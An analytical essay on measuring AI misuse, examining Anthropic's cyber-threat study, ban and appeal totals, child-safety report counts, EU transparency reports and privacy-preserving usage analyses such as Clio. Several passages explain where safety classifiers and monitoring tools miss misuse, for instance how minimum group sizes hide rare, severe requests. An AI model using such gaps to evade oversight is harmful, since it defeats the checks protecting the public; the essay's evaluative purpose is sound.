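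Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards riskier work. They note that use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But they call this shift subtle, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. The scores changed far more than the recorded behaviour did. Attackers may have changed in ways ATT&CK cannot record, such as giving Claude more autonomy, but the mismatch is a reason to take other explanations seriously.

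One possible explanation for the higher scores is that the models improved. A more capable model scores more vulnerability points even if the same people ask it for the same things. Fewer refusals might also raise scores by letting attackers get further. Anthropic could test both explanations by comparing scores by model version and giving the same requests to the older and newer models.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may also have contributed. They seem to mean that Anthropic got better at finding dangerous accounts. But better detection could also raise the scores directly, because Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate risk. An account that set off two detectors in April might set off five in December for the same behaviour. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to rescore accounts from both halves with one fixed set of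 detectors and one version of Claude as grader, without showing Claude the dates. It would also need to run the newer detectors over whatever older traffic it still has, to find the accounts it missed.

Selection could also raise the share of riskier accounts in the sample, even if the attackers had not changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts for cyber misuse in each half-year, and that 200 of them are medium risk or higher both times. In the first half, it has enough detail to code half of those 200 and a quarter of the other 800, which gives 100 riskier accounts out of 300, or 33%. In the second half, its investigators are busier, and it can code half of the riskier accounts but only a tenth of the rest, which gives 100 out of 180, or 56%. Anthropic could show whether this happened by publishing how many cyber accounts it banned in each half and what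 share of each risk level it coded.

The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and several are probably true at once. They give even less support to the study's claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Guru and colleagues do not give the number of accounts in each half. When Anthropic added the twelfth month, the sample grew by 39 accounts, from 793 to 832, compared with an average of 72 a month before that. This is not evidence of growth, and it is only weak evidence of a decline because recent accounts may take time to investigate.

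The study is also cited for a stronger claim, that AI lets unskilled attackers work at the level of skilled ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats this as the most consequential finding. The evidence in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. One would expect such a result if Claude were supplying the missing skill, but also if Anthropic could code unskilled actors only when they had tried many techniques. Nobody measured what these people could do without Claude, or how well the techniques worked.

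Verizon's records of actual break-ins offer a loose check on results. Of the techniques for getting into a system that attackers used Claude for, 44% were phishing. Phishing started 16% of the breaches in Verizon's own data, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI help may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. However, the number of phishing breaches could have risen even though their share did not, and Verizon's breach data end in November 2025. Verizon also found that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques, those used by at most one known piece of malware. Most of what attackers wanted from Claude was already available in dozens of existing tools.

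### The 67% headline

The day after the study came out, Blockchain.News published *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026). Its first sentence repeats the title's claim, applying the 67% to the accounts that Anthropic banned for policy violations over the year. Its second sentence gives the correct numbers, 560 out of 832.

The 67% is a share of the 832 accounts in the sample, not of all the accounts Anthropic banned. Between July and December 2025 alone, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations (Anthropic, 2026). If 67% of those had taken part in cyberattacks, there would have been about 970,000 attackers in six months. The study found 560 accounts writing malware over a whole year, which equals about 0.04% of that half-year's bans. The true share of malware writers among banned accounts could be higher, because Anthropic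 did not code every account, but we can't estimate it from this study.

The headline also misdescribes the numerator. Anthropic banned all 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, so 100% of the sample was involved in cyber misuse. The 67% refers to writing malware. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* avoided the denominator error by quoting Anthropic's statement that the 832 were "just a subset" of the accounts it had banned.

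A related mistake is easier to make and survives even when the denominator is right. Since 80% of the sampled accounts misused Claude Code, a reader might conclude that people who use Claude Code are especially likely to be attackers. But the share of attackers who use Claude Code is a different quantity from the share of Claude Code users who are attackers. Bayes' rule connects them (the vertical bar means "among"):

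P(attacker | Claude Code) = P(Claude Code | attacker) × P(attacker) / P(Claude Code)

The study supplies at most the first term on the right. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 belong to would-be attackers, and 800 of those use the coding tool. The rest of the calculation depends on how many of the other accounts use the tool.

| | 20% of all accounts use the tool | 80% of all accounts use the tool |
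|---|---|---|
| Accounts that use it | 2 million | 8 million |
| Attackers among them | 800 | 800 |
| Attackers as a share of its users | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Attackers as a share of other accounts | 0.0025% | 0.01% |

Guru and colleagues do not say what share of ordinary accounts use Claude Code, so their 80% fits either column. If a fifth of accounts use it, its users are 16 times as likely as other customers to be attackers, though only one in 2,500 users is an attacker, but if four-fifths use it, its users are no more likely to be attackers than anyone else.

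## Counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports

The 832 coded accounts are a tiny fraction of the accounts Anthropic has banned. Every six months, Anthropic publishes on its website the total number of bans, along with how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. Selective publication is less of a problem here because the total includes routine cases as well as notable ones. Even so, changes in misuse alone probably can't explain how the numbers vary.

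| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

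Anthropic published the first row in February 2025 and the last in July 2026. The percentages come from its rounded counts. If these totals tracked misuse of Claude, misuse would have fallen by more than a third in early 2025 and then grown more than sixteenfold within a year.

### Appeals and mistaken bans

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that a provider bans. Neither of the last two columns has harmless accounts as its denominator, so neither can be read as Anthropic's error rate.

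The rate of overturns per appeal covers only people who appealed, and in early 2026 there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Someone who has lost a tool they need for work has a strong reason to appeal, whereas a spammer with a thousand accounts may just open new ones. The rate of overturns per ban errs in the other direction, because it counts everyone who didn't appeal as rightly banned. Using either rate to measure mistaken bans also requires assuming that every overturned ban was a mistake, when Anthropic may sometimes just be giving a user a second chance.

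The two percentages give a rough range for the number of mistaken bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires the number of harmless accounts, which Anthropic does not publish. If there were 100 million (an invented figure), the rate would be between 0.04% and 1.2%.

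A single mistake can also cover many accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that the firm's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X and later wrote that Anthropic had restored access and that the ban was apparently a false positive. Anthropic had told the firm that staff reviewed the automated findings before the ban. Staff can't have reviewed many bans at length, since 11.4 million bans in six months is about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

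The 10.5% success rate for appeals was the highest in the series and more than three times that of the previous half-year. Appeals rose nearly eightfold, in step with bans, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become readier to admit them. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), an angry article that the Chinese technology site reposted in October 2026, treats the same 10.5% rate as evidence that appealing is nearly pointless.

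### The rise to 11.4 million

For the first half of 2025, Anthropic listed only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. With its next total, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and its policy on supported regions. A ban on a student in Moscow who asked Claude for calculus help would therefore count the same as a ban on someone who asked for ransomware.

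Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had tightened the regional rules a few months earlier. The change barred companies owned or controlled by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* explains. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore that was already a customer could therefore break the rules without changing anything it did.

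Bans roughly doubled in the half-year when Anthropic widened its stated grounds for them. Some of that increase may come from regional enforcement, but the new wording could also describe more fully what Anthropic was already doing, in which case the earlier totals include regional bans too. Bans then rose eightfold in the first half of 2026. Wider grounds cannot by themselves explain that rise, because the wording was the same as in the previous half-year. Anthropic may have enforced the same rules much more strictly.

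Anthropic has not publicly explained the rise or broken down the 11.4 million bans by reason. Several partial explanations have been suggested, but the evidence for each covers only a small fraction of the bans. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* recounts. That number is about 0.2% of the bans. In May, users in Russia complained of a wave of bans. 24 Канал's *Claude почав масово блокувати акаунти росіян* puts the number affected at several hundred, though many more cases may have gone unreported.

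Automated sign-ups are the most obvious explanation for so many bans, but the appeal rate is weak evidence against a surge in bots. It barely changed, from 3.6 appeals per 100 bans to 3.5, when it might have fallen if Anthropic had started banning millions of bots, since those bans would probably draw fewer appeals. The evidence is weak because account sellers can file appeals by script and the earlier totals may also have consisted mostly of bots.

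IT之家 repeats one complaint from a user who said their account was banned within 15 minutes of registering, before they had sent any messages. Anthropic has not confirmed the complaint. If such bans are common, a large part of the total is unrelated to what users asked Claude to do or how it answered.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Anthropic's CyberTipline count has risen even faster than its count of bans, but its methods and unit of counting changed over the same period.

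| Half-year | Anthropic's count | Unit | Detection methods that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. It can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, but classifiers can. A provider that adds a classifier will report more even if its users behave as before.

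Hash matching, rather than the new classifier, accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of the 15,079 reports to hash matching and 2,018 to the classifier. Another 193 concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children, and Anthropic does not account for the other 254. The number of reports from hash matching in the first half of 2026 was about 20 times the number of pieces of content it had detected a year earlier. More people may have been uploading such images, but growth in ordinary use, a larger database or wider scanning would have had the same effect.

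The number of reports can differ from the number of pieces of content, since one report may contain several images and one image may appear in several reports. But OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives nearly equal figures for the first half of 2026, with 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content. If the ratio is similar at Anthropic, the change of unit accounts for little of the rise in Anthropic's count.

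OpenAI's reports increased by 69% from the first half of 2025, when it filed 75,027. MediaPost cites an estimate by Wired that OpenAI filed 80 times as many reports in early 2025 as in early 2024, which implies fewer than a thousand in the earlier period. A rise in the number of offenders could not plausibly explain an 80-fold increase on its own. More users, more image uploads and more staff to review what the detectors find would each raise the count.

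OpenAI's total is not a count of offenders or images either. OpenAI may file several reports on the same user, and when it learns more about an especially serious case, it files a supplementary report, which adds one to the total. A team that investigates thoroughly will therefore appear to have more abuse on its platform than a team that files only once.

These counts are especially weak evidence of the models' dispositions. The hash matches in Anthropic's count are images users uploaded, so Claude did not make them. OpenAI reports "all instances of CSAM, including uploads and requests", and a request is reportable whether or not the model refuses it.

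Comparing the two companies' report counts is no more helpful. OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but ChatGPT's audience is much larger than Claude's. Anthropic also scans only the services it runs itself. A report about an abuse image sent to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which has its own scanning, would presumably appear in Amazon's figures.

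### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the number of reports with some connection to generative AI as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them and reported whatever the scanner flagged, so its count does not measure how people used AI.

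Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 items the scanner had flagged and found that 99.60% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. By Amazon's account, then, nearly three-quarters of the year's AI-linked reports involved neither abuse material nor anyone using an AI model.

The 99.60% is the share of flagged items that were harmless, not the share of harmless items that the scanner flagged. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner flagged at most about 0.055% of the harmless ones, so a tool can have a very low false-positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it flags an item. The same would be true of a system for banning accounts if violators were rare enough, so a low false-positive rate does not establish that most bans are deserved.

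*The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon's account became public only in January 2026, in a Bloomberg investigation republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that it had set its scanner's threshold low to avoid missing anything.

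In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to the reporting form. Companies tick the same "Generative AI" box for an old photograph in a training set, a new image made by a model and a written request that a model refused, so these reports can look alike unless the company adds a note. Amazon added almost no detail, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the company's reports did not even include the file or its fingerprint. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

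In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of what remained once it set Amazon's reports aside, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| AI-linked reports in 2025, without Amazon's AI division | Number |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded image and a written prompt | Over 30,000 |
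| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | Over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's conclusion from the Bloomberg article that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume" now looks too optimistic. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material, which is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. But most of those reports are in the fourth row, which NCMEC describes in one place as users who alter files and in another as users who "engage or alter" them. The second description might include people who only uploaded a file. Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly involve material that an AI system had produced, and they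 include reports of people who only possessed it.

The same box can also make the count too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in these reports as AI-generated, but the companies that sent them had marked just over 11,000. The labels were therefore unreliable in both directions, since companies also put a million irrelevant reports into the AI category.

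Legislation can also raise totals by making reporting more complete. The REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC calls the increase a direct result of the law and considers the higher figure closer to the truth, which seems right.

### The European transparency reports

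The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish yearly figures on how they moderate content, using a common template. Despite the shared template, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that the data may not be comparable across services or even across reporting periods.

OpenAI's figures cover people in the EU who used ChatGPT, its search feature, its catalogue of custom chatbots, the Sora video generator or OpenAI's developer forum during 2025. They omit the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Deleting a forum post counts as moderation, as closing a ChatGPT account does, even though forum posts are messages between developers and have nothing to do with the use of a model.

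The template counts actions, so if OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it, that counts as two. It records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so that figure doesn't distinguish users who were warned and kept using the service from users who lost access. Complaints from the public appear under the category the complainant chose, even when OpenAI found no violation.

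Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower, covering the last eight months of 2025 and the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. In some of the actions it reports, the outside company that supplies Claude's search results blocked web addresses. Such a block limits what Claude can find, and it can happen even if no user asked for anything improper.

Anthropic describes Claude's training, including how Claude learns to recognise disguised requests for harmful content, as a protection "in addition to" the moderation that the report covers. This suggests that the figures leave out refusals after which Anthropic takes no further action. A model that refused more often might even lower the moderation count, because the other systems would have less to act on.

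### Floors and missing denominators

An enforcement total can still provide a minimum count of accounts that broke a provider's rules. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong no more often than the appealed ones, Anthropic correctly banned at least 10 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The number of people involved could be far smaller, and the number who did anything harmful could be even smaller.

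The totals also measure a company's enforcement effort fairly well. A company that bans 63,000 accounts a day has built a large enforcement system, and one that files 126,000 child-safety reports in six months is looking for child-safety violations. A company that reported nothing would deserve more suspicion, especially if millions of its users could upload images.

Calculating a rate of harmful use from ban totals would require the number of accounts, a breakdown of bans by the rule broken, and some estimate of how many violators Anthropic missed. Without these, the same totals are consistent with very different changes in harmful use. If the number of accounts had doubled between late 2025 and early 2026 while Anthropic went from catching 20% of violators to catching 80%, bans would have risen eightfold with no change in the share of accounts breaking the rules. If the number of accounts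 and the detection rate had both stayed the same, the same rise in bans would mean that this share had risen about eightfold.

Anthropic has recently published one figure with a denominator. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. It adds that the violations include unauthorised resale and use from countries where Claude is not available, and that Anthropic tightened its checks on users in August and September. Those checks came too late to affect the 11.4 million figure, but they may well increase the next total.

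The 5% to 7% could be much too high or much too low as an estimate of harmful use, because it includes resellers who pass on harmless requests and leaves out people with free accounts who ask for help with a nerve agent.

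## Privacy-preserving analyses of what people use the models for

To estimate how often people ask a model for each kind of thing, a provider has to analyze ordinary conversations, most of which no investigator would ever open. These conversations include medical problems, business plans and personal letters, so providers that want to publish statistics about them need a method that doesn't involve staff reading them. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. OpenAI uses a different method for ChatGPT. Both companies' analyses are much better evidence about exposure than threat reports or ban totals, but they are weakest on rare and serious misuse, partly because of the steps that protect users' privacy.

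### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the tool turns a random sample of conversations into a map of topics.

1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software records simpler attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups, often thousands of them.
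3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Clio discards every group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still include private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "Assistance writing a dark comedy" might appear under "Writing assistance".

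Researchers at Anthropic see only the descriptions and the counts. The process is cheap, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set covering 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs. Some of these topics overlapped, and Claude's evasiveness about such material probably made both the test conversations and the sorting worse. The researchers also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors were in long conversations about several things, where Claude sometimes left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

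The artificial topics had about a thousand conversations each, so these tests provide little evidence about how well Clio handles rare requests. If one conversation in 100,000 were about nerve agents, and Clio wrongly put 0.1% of the others in the same group, that group would contain about 100 misplaced conversations for every real one.

Clio's first published results covered a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans in October 2024. The largest category was web and mobile app development, with 10.4% of conversations. Content creation and communication followed with 9.2%, and academic research and writing with 7.2%, according to the list on software developer Simon Willison's blog. The top ten categories made up about 61% of use, and none is a kind of misuse.

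The mix of uses depends heavily on who the users are. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elder care. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset from a website where people compare models, they found a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

### Clio as an enforcement tool

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, and when it does, it removes several privacy protections. The results include small groups of conversations, no model audits the descriptions, and a few authorised staff can trace a group to the accounts involved. Staff investigate before banning an account and do not rely on a Clio group alone.

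This is useful because some misuse is visible only across many accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. That content did break the rules, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation and acted because the accounts were coordinated.

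Cases like the keyword network are hard to capture with any measure of disposition. Claude gave each account an ordinary answer to an ordinary request, so nothing would look wrong in a test of its responses to single requests. The misuse was in the number of requests and the coordination behind them, which are facts about exposure.

Clio has also given a rare look at how much Anthropic's other detectors miss. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024, had Claude rate how concerning each one was, and compared the ratings with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed across groups of conversations, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged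 harmless material, including CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The 60% and the 31% would be detection rates only if every conversation in those groups broke the rules, and nobody checked that. Claude may also have refused in a conversation that the classifiers missed.

Even without the minimum sizes, Clio would still look for similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

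### What people use ChatGPT for

Clio derives its categories from the conversations, which helps it find things nobody thought to look for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses categories fixed in advance, which makes it easier to follow changes from month to month. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as a working paper. It reports that by July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week.

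The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software first removed identifying details. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, then read each message along with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to one of 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven topics. None of the researchers saw the text of any message. To check the labels, they compared the model's labels with people's labels on a public set of chatbot conversations.

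| Topic | Share of messages, mid-2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | About 29% | About 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | About 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | Just over 7% |

Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2% with an earlier Anthropic study, in which 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were about programming. The comparison is loose because the Anthropic figure excludes conversations unrelated to work. But if Claude's users do write far more code, Claude will probably receive more requests for malicious code per million conversations, even if the two models respond to such requests in the same way.

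None of the 24 categories is for misuse. A phishing email would probably count as "personal writing or communication", and the fake group chat that Cambodian scammers had ChatGPT translate would count as "translation". So the study could not have measured the share of messages that help with scams, even if its sample had included everyone.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, extends the series to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Excluding Codex could matter a good deal for misuse, since most of the accounts in Anthropic's cyber study had misused Claude Code, a tool of the same kind.

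### The people left out of the ChatGPT sample

Chatterji and colleagues excluded some users from their sample of 1.1 million conversations, and several of these exclusions probably removed harmful use.

| Left out of the sample | Harmful use that may go with it |
|---|---|
| Banned or deactivated accounts | Most of the serious misuse that OpenAI has detected |
| Users who say they are under 18 | Conversations that may harm teenagers |
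| Deleted conversations | Requests that people wanted to hide or regretted |
| Users who opted out of having their messages train models | Misuse by people who are careful about their data |
| Users who had not logged in | Misuse by people who avoid registering |
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | Misuse through an employer's or university's account |

Some of these gaps are probably small. Logged-out users were a minority, and most people who opt out of training presumably just value their privacy. The sample also still includes minors who claimed to be adults.

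Leaving out banned accounts is the most serious problem for studying misuse, because the amount of misuse this removes depends on how well OpenAI detects it. Suppose that 100 in every million messages come from people misusing ChatGPT. If OpenAI has banned the accounts behind half of those messages, 50 are left for the sample, and if it has banned the accounts behind 90% of them, 10 are left. Better detection therefore raises a provider's ban total and lowers the misuse in its usage sample, even when people are asking for the same things.

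The study's purpose was to find out what ordinary people do with ChatGPT, and a network of spam accounts would distort the results, so this limitation doesn't weaken it as economics. However, its categories are not evidence that misuse is rare.

### Volume and mix in the expected-harm formula

Usage analyses supply two of the terms in the expected-harm formula, the volume N and the mix q(c), and they do this well for common kinds of situation. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million ChatGPT messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. If the mix of requests, the model's disposition and the severity of each harmful answer had stayed the same, expected harm would have grown 5.8-fold in that year.

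Shares of messages can mislead without the total volume. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, but based on the June totals, it rose from about 54 million messages a day to about 130 million. A model with an unchanged tendency to write insecure or malicious code would have had more than twice as many opportunities to do it.

The totals are exact counts for all the consumer plans, but the shares come from a sample that excludes some users. Multiplying the two therefore also assumes that the excluded people use ChatGPT in much the same way as those in the sample. That seems reasonable for estimating how many people ask for recipes, but it is a poor assumption for estimating fraud.

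Messages about relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of the total, or about 50 million a day. If one in 100,000 received a harmful answer, there would be about 500 harmful answers a day, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be about 50,000. The study can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because it classified what people wanted from ChatGPT and did not assess whether the answers were harmful.

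The method could also be used to study the answers. Tamkin and colleagues mention that Anthropic's analysts can colour Clio's map by the fraction of refusals in each group. If Anthropic published those fractions for the larger groups, outsiders could learn something about how Claude behaves in ordinary use, but only if they also knew how many of the requests Claude should have refused.

### Why minimum group sizes hide severe misuse

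The rule that removes small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also removes rare, very dangerous requests, which can account for most of the expected harm. For example, a provider might analyse a million conversations and publish only groups of at least 50.

| Kind of request | Conversations | Answered harmfully | Harm per harmful answer | Expected harm | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
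| Spam | 5,000 | 40% | 1 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Phishing emails | 500 | 10% | 20 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Help with a dangerous pathogen | 5 | 2% | 100,000 | 10,000 | No |

The pathogen requests make up less than 0.1% of the harmful requests but account for 77% of the expected harm. Someone who saw only the published groups would think the service's main problem was spam.

Five such conversations might not form a separate group that Clio could drop. K-means places every conversation in some group, so the five could end up among hundreds of harmless ones under a title like "Assist with microbiology research". Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish.

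A larger sample can help with rare requests, but not with requests from only one user. If one conversation in a million contains a particular request, a provider would need to analyse about 50 million conversations to expect 50 examples. That would cost about $24,000 at Clio's 2024 prices, which Anthropic could easily afford. But the minimum for publishing a group applies to accounts as well as conversations, so a single heavy user never qualifies. The consultant who used Claude to build Mali's surveillance platform could have had a thousand conversations about it, and they still would not have formed a publishable group.

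### The Anthropic Insights pilot

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff could query Clio. That year, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Anthropic announced the pilot in August and believes it is the first time outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

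The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. This helps more in judging severity than a list of topics does, since a mistake in a legal letter can do more damage than one in a poem. People led the work in nearly three-quarters of conversations, with Claude supporting them, and they tended to change its output before using it, which should catch some mistakes. The Oxford group's early results link refusals and disagreement by Claude to pushback from users. METR's preliminary finding is that newer models save programmers more time.

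The outside groups were independent in some respects. They chose the questions and can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) limits the company's right of review to user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its rules. Anthropic also released the aggregate results, so anyone can check how the groups interpreted them.

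But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly, because the groups never saw them. They practised on WildChat, a public dataset where they could compare the labels with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

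The samples left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample of Claude Code conversations also came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and these people may be less likely than others to be hiding something.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group before sharing it. They redacted or removed groups covering 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but outsiders learned less about how the safeguards failed, which bears on how the product tends to behave, than about what people attempted.

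Some misuse did appear in the results, and it would be natural to count it. Anthropic strongly advises against this. Its instructions to Claude express a slight preference for titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a group's title may fit its worst conversations better than its typical ones. A question that asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation will get a problem for every conversation. Legal guidance can turn into "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with the user can turn into "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, with an option for "nothing notable". (Its study of how conversations may disempower users, which draws on Clio's privacy framework, belongs with such estimates of prevalence.)

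Anthropic adds that the original accuracy tests covered only conversation topics. Nobody validated Clio's judgements of how the model behaved or how the user felt, so the 94% figure does not support claims about how often Claude flattered or refused people.

### The dispute over privacy

The reason to accept all these limits is that they protect users, but researchers disagree about how well they do so. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped and summarised the conversations. When the summaries quoted users directly, planted strings leaked in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Combining a minimum group size of 25 conversations with automatic redaction stopped every leak.

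This was not a test of Clio, which instructs Claude to leave private details out of its descriptions. The minimum group size cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32, a drop of 41%, but the remaining groups still held about 93% of the planted strings. If the strings were spread fairly evenly, the minimum removed a large share of the topics but only a small share of the conversations. It would then hardly affect a summary of common use, but would hide much of what a search for unusual use is meant to find.

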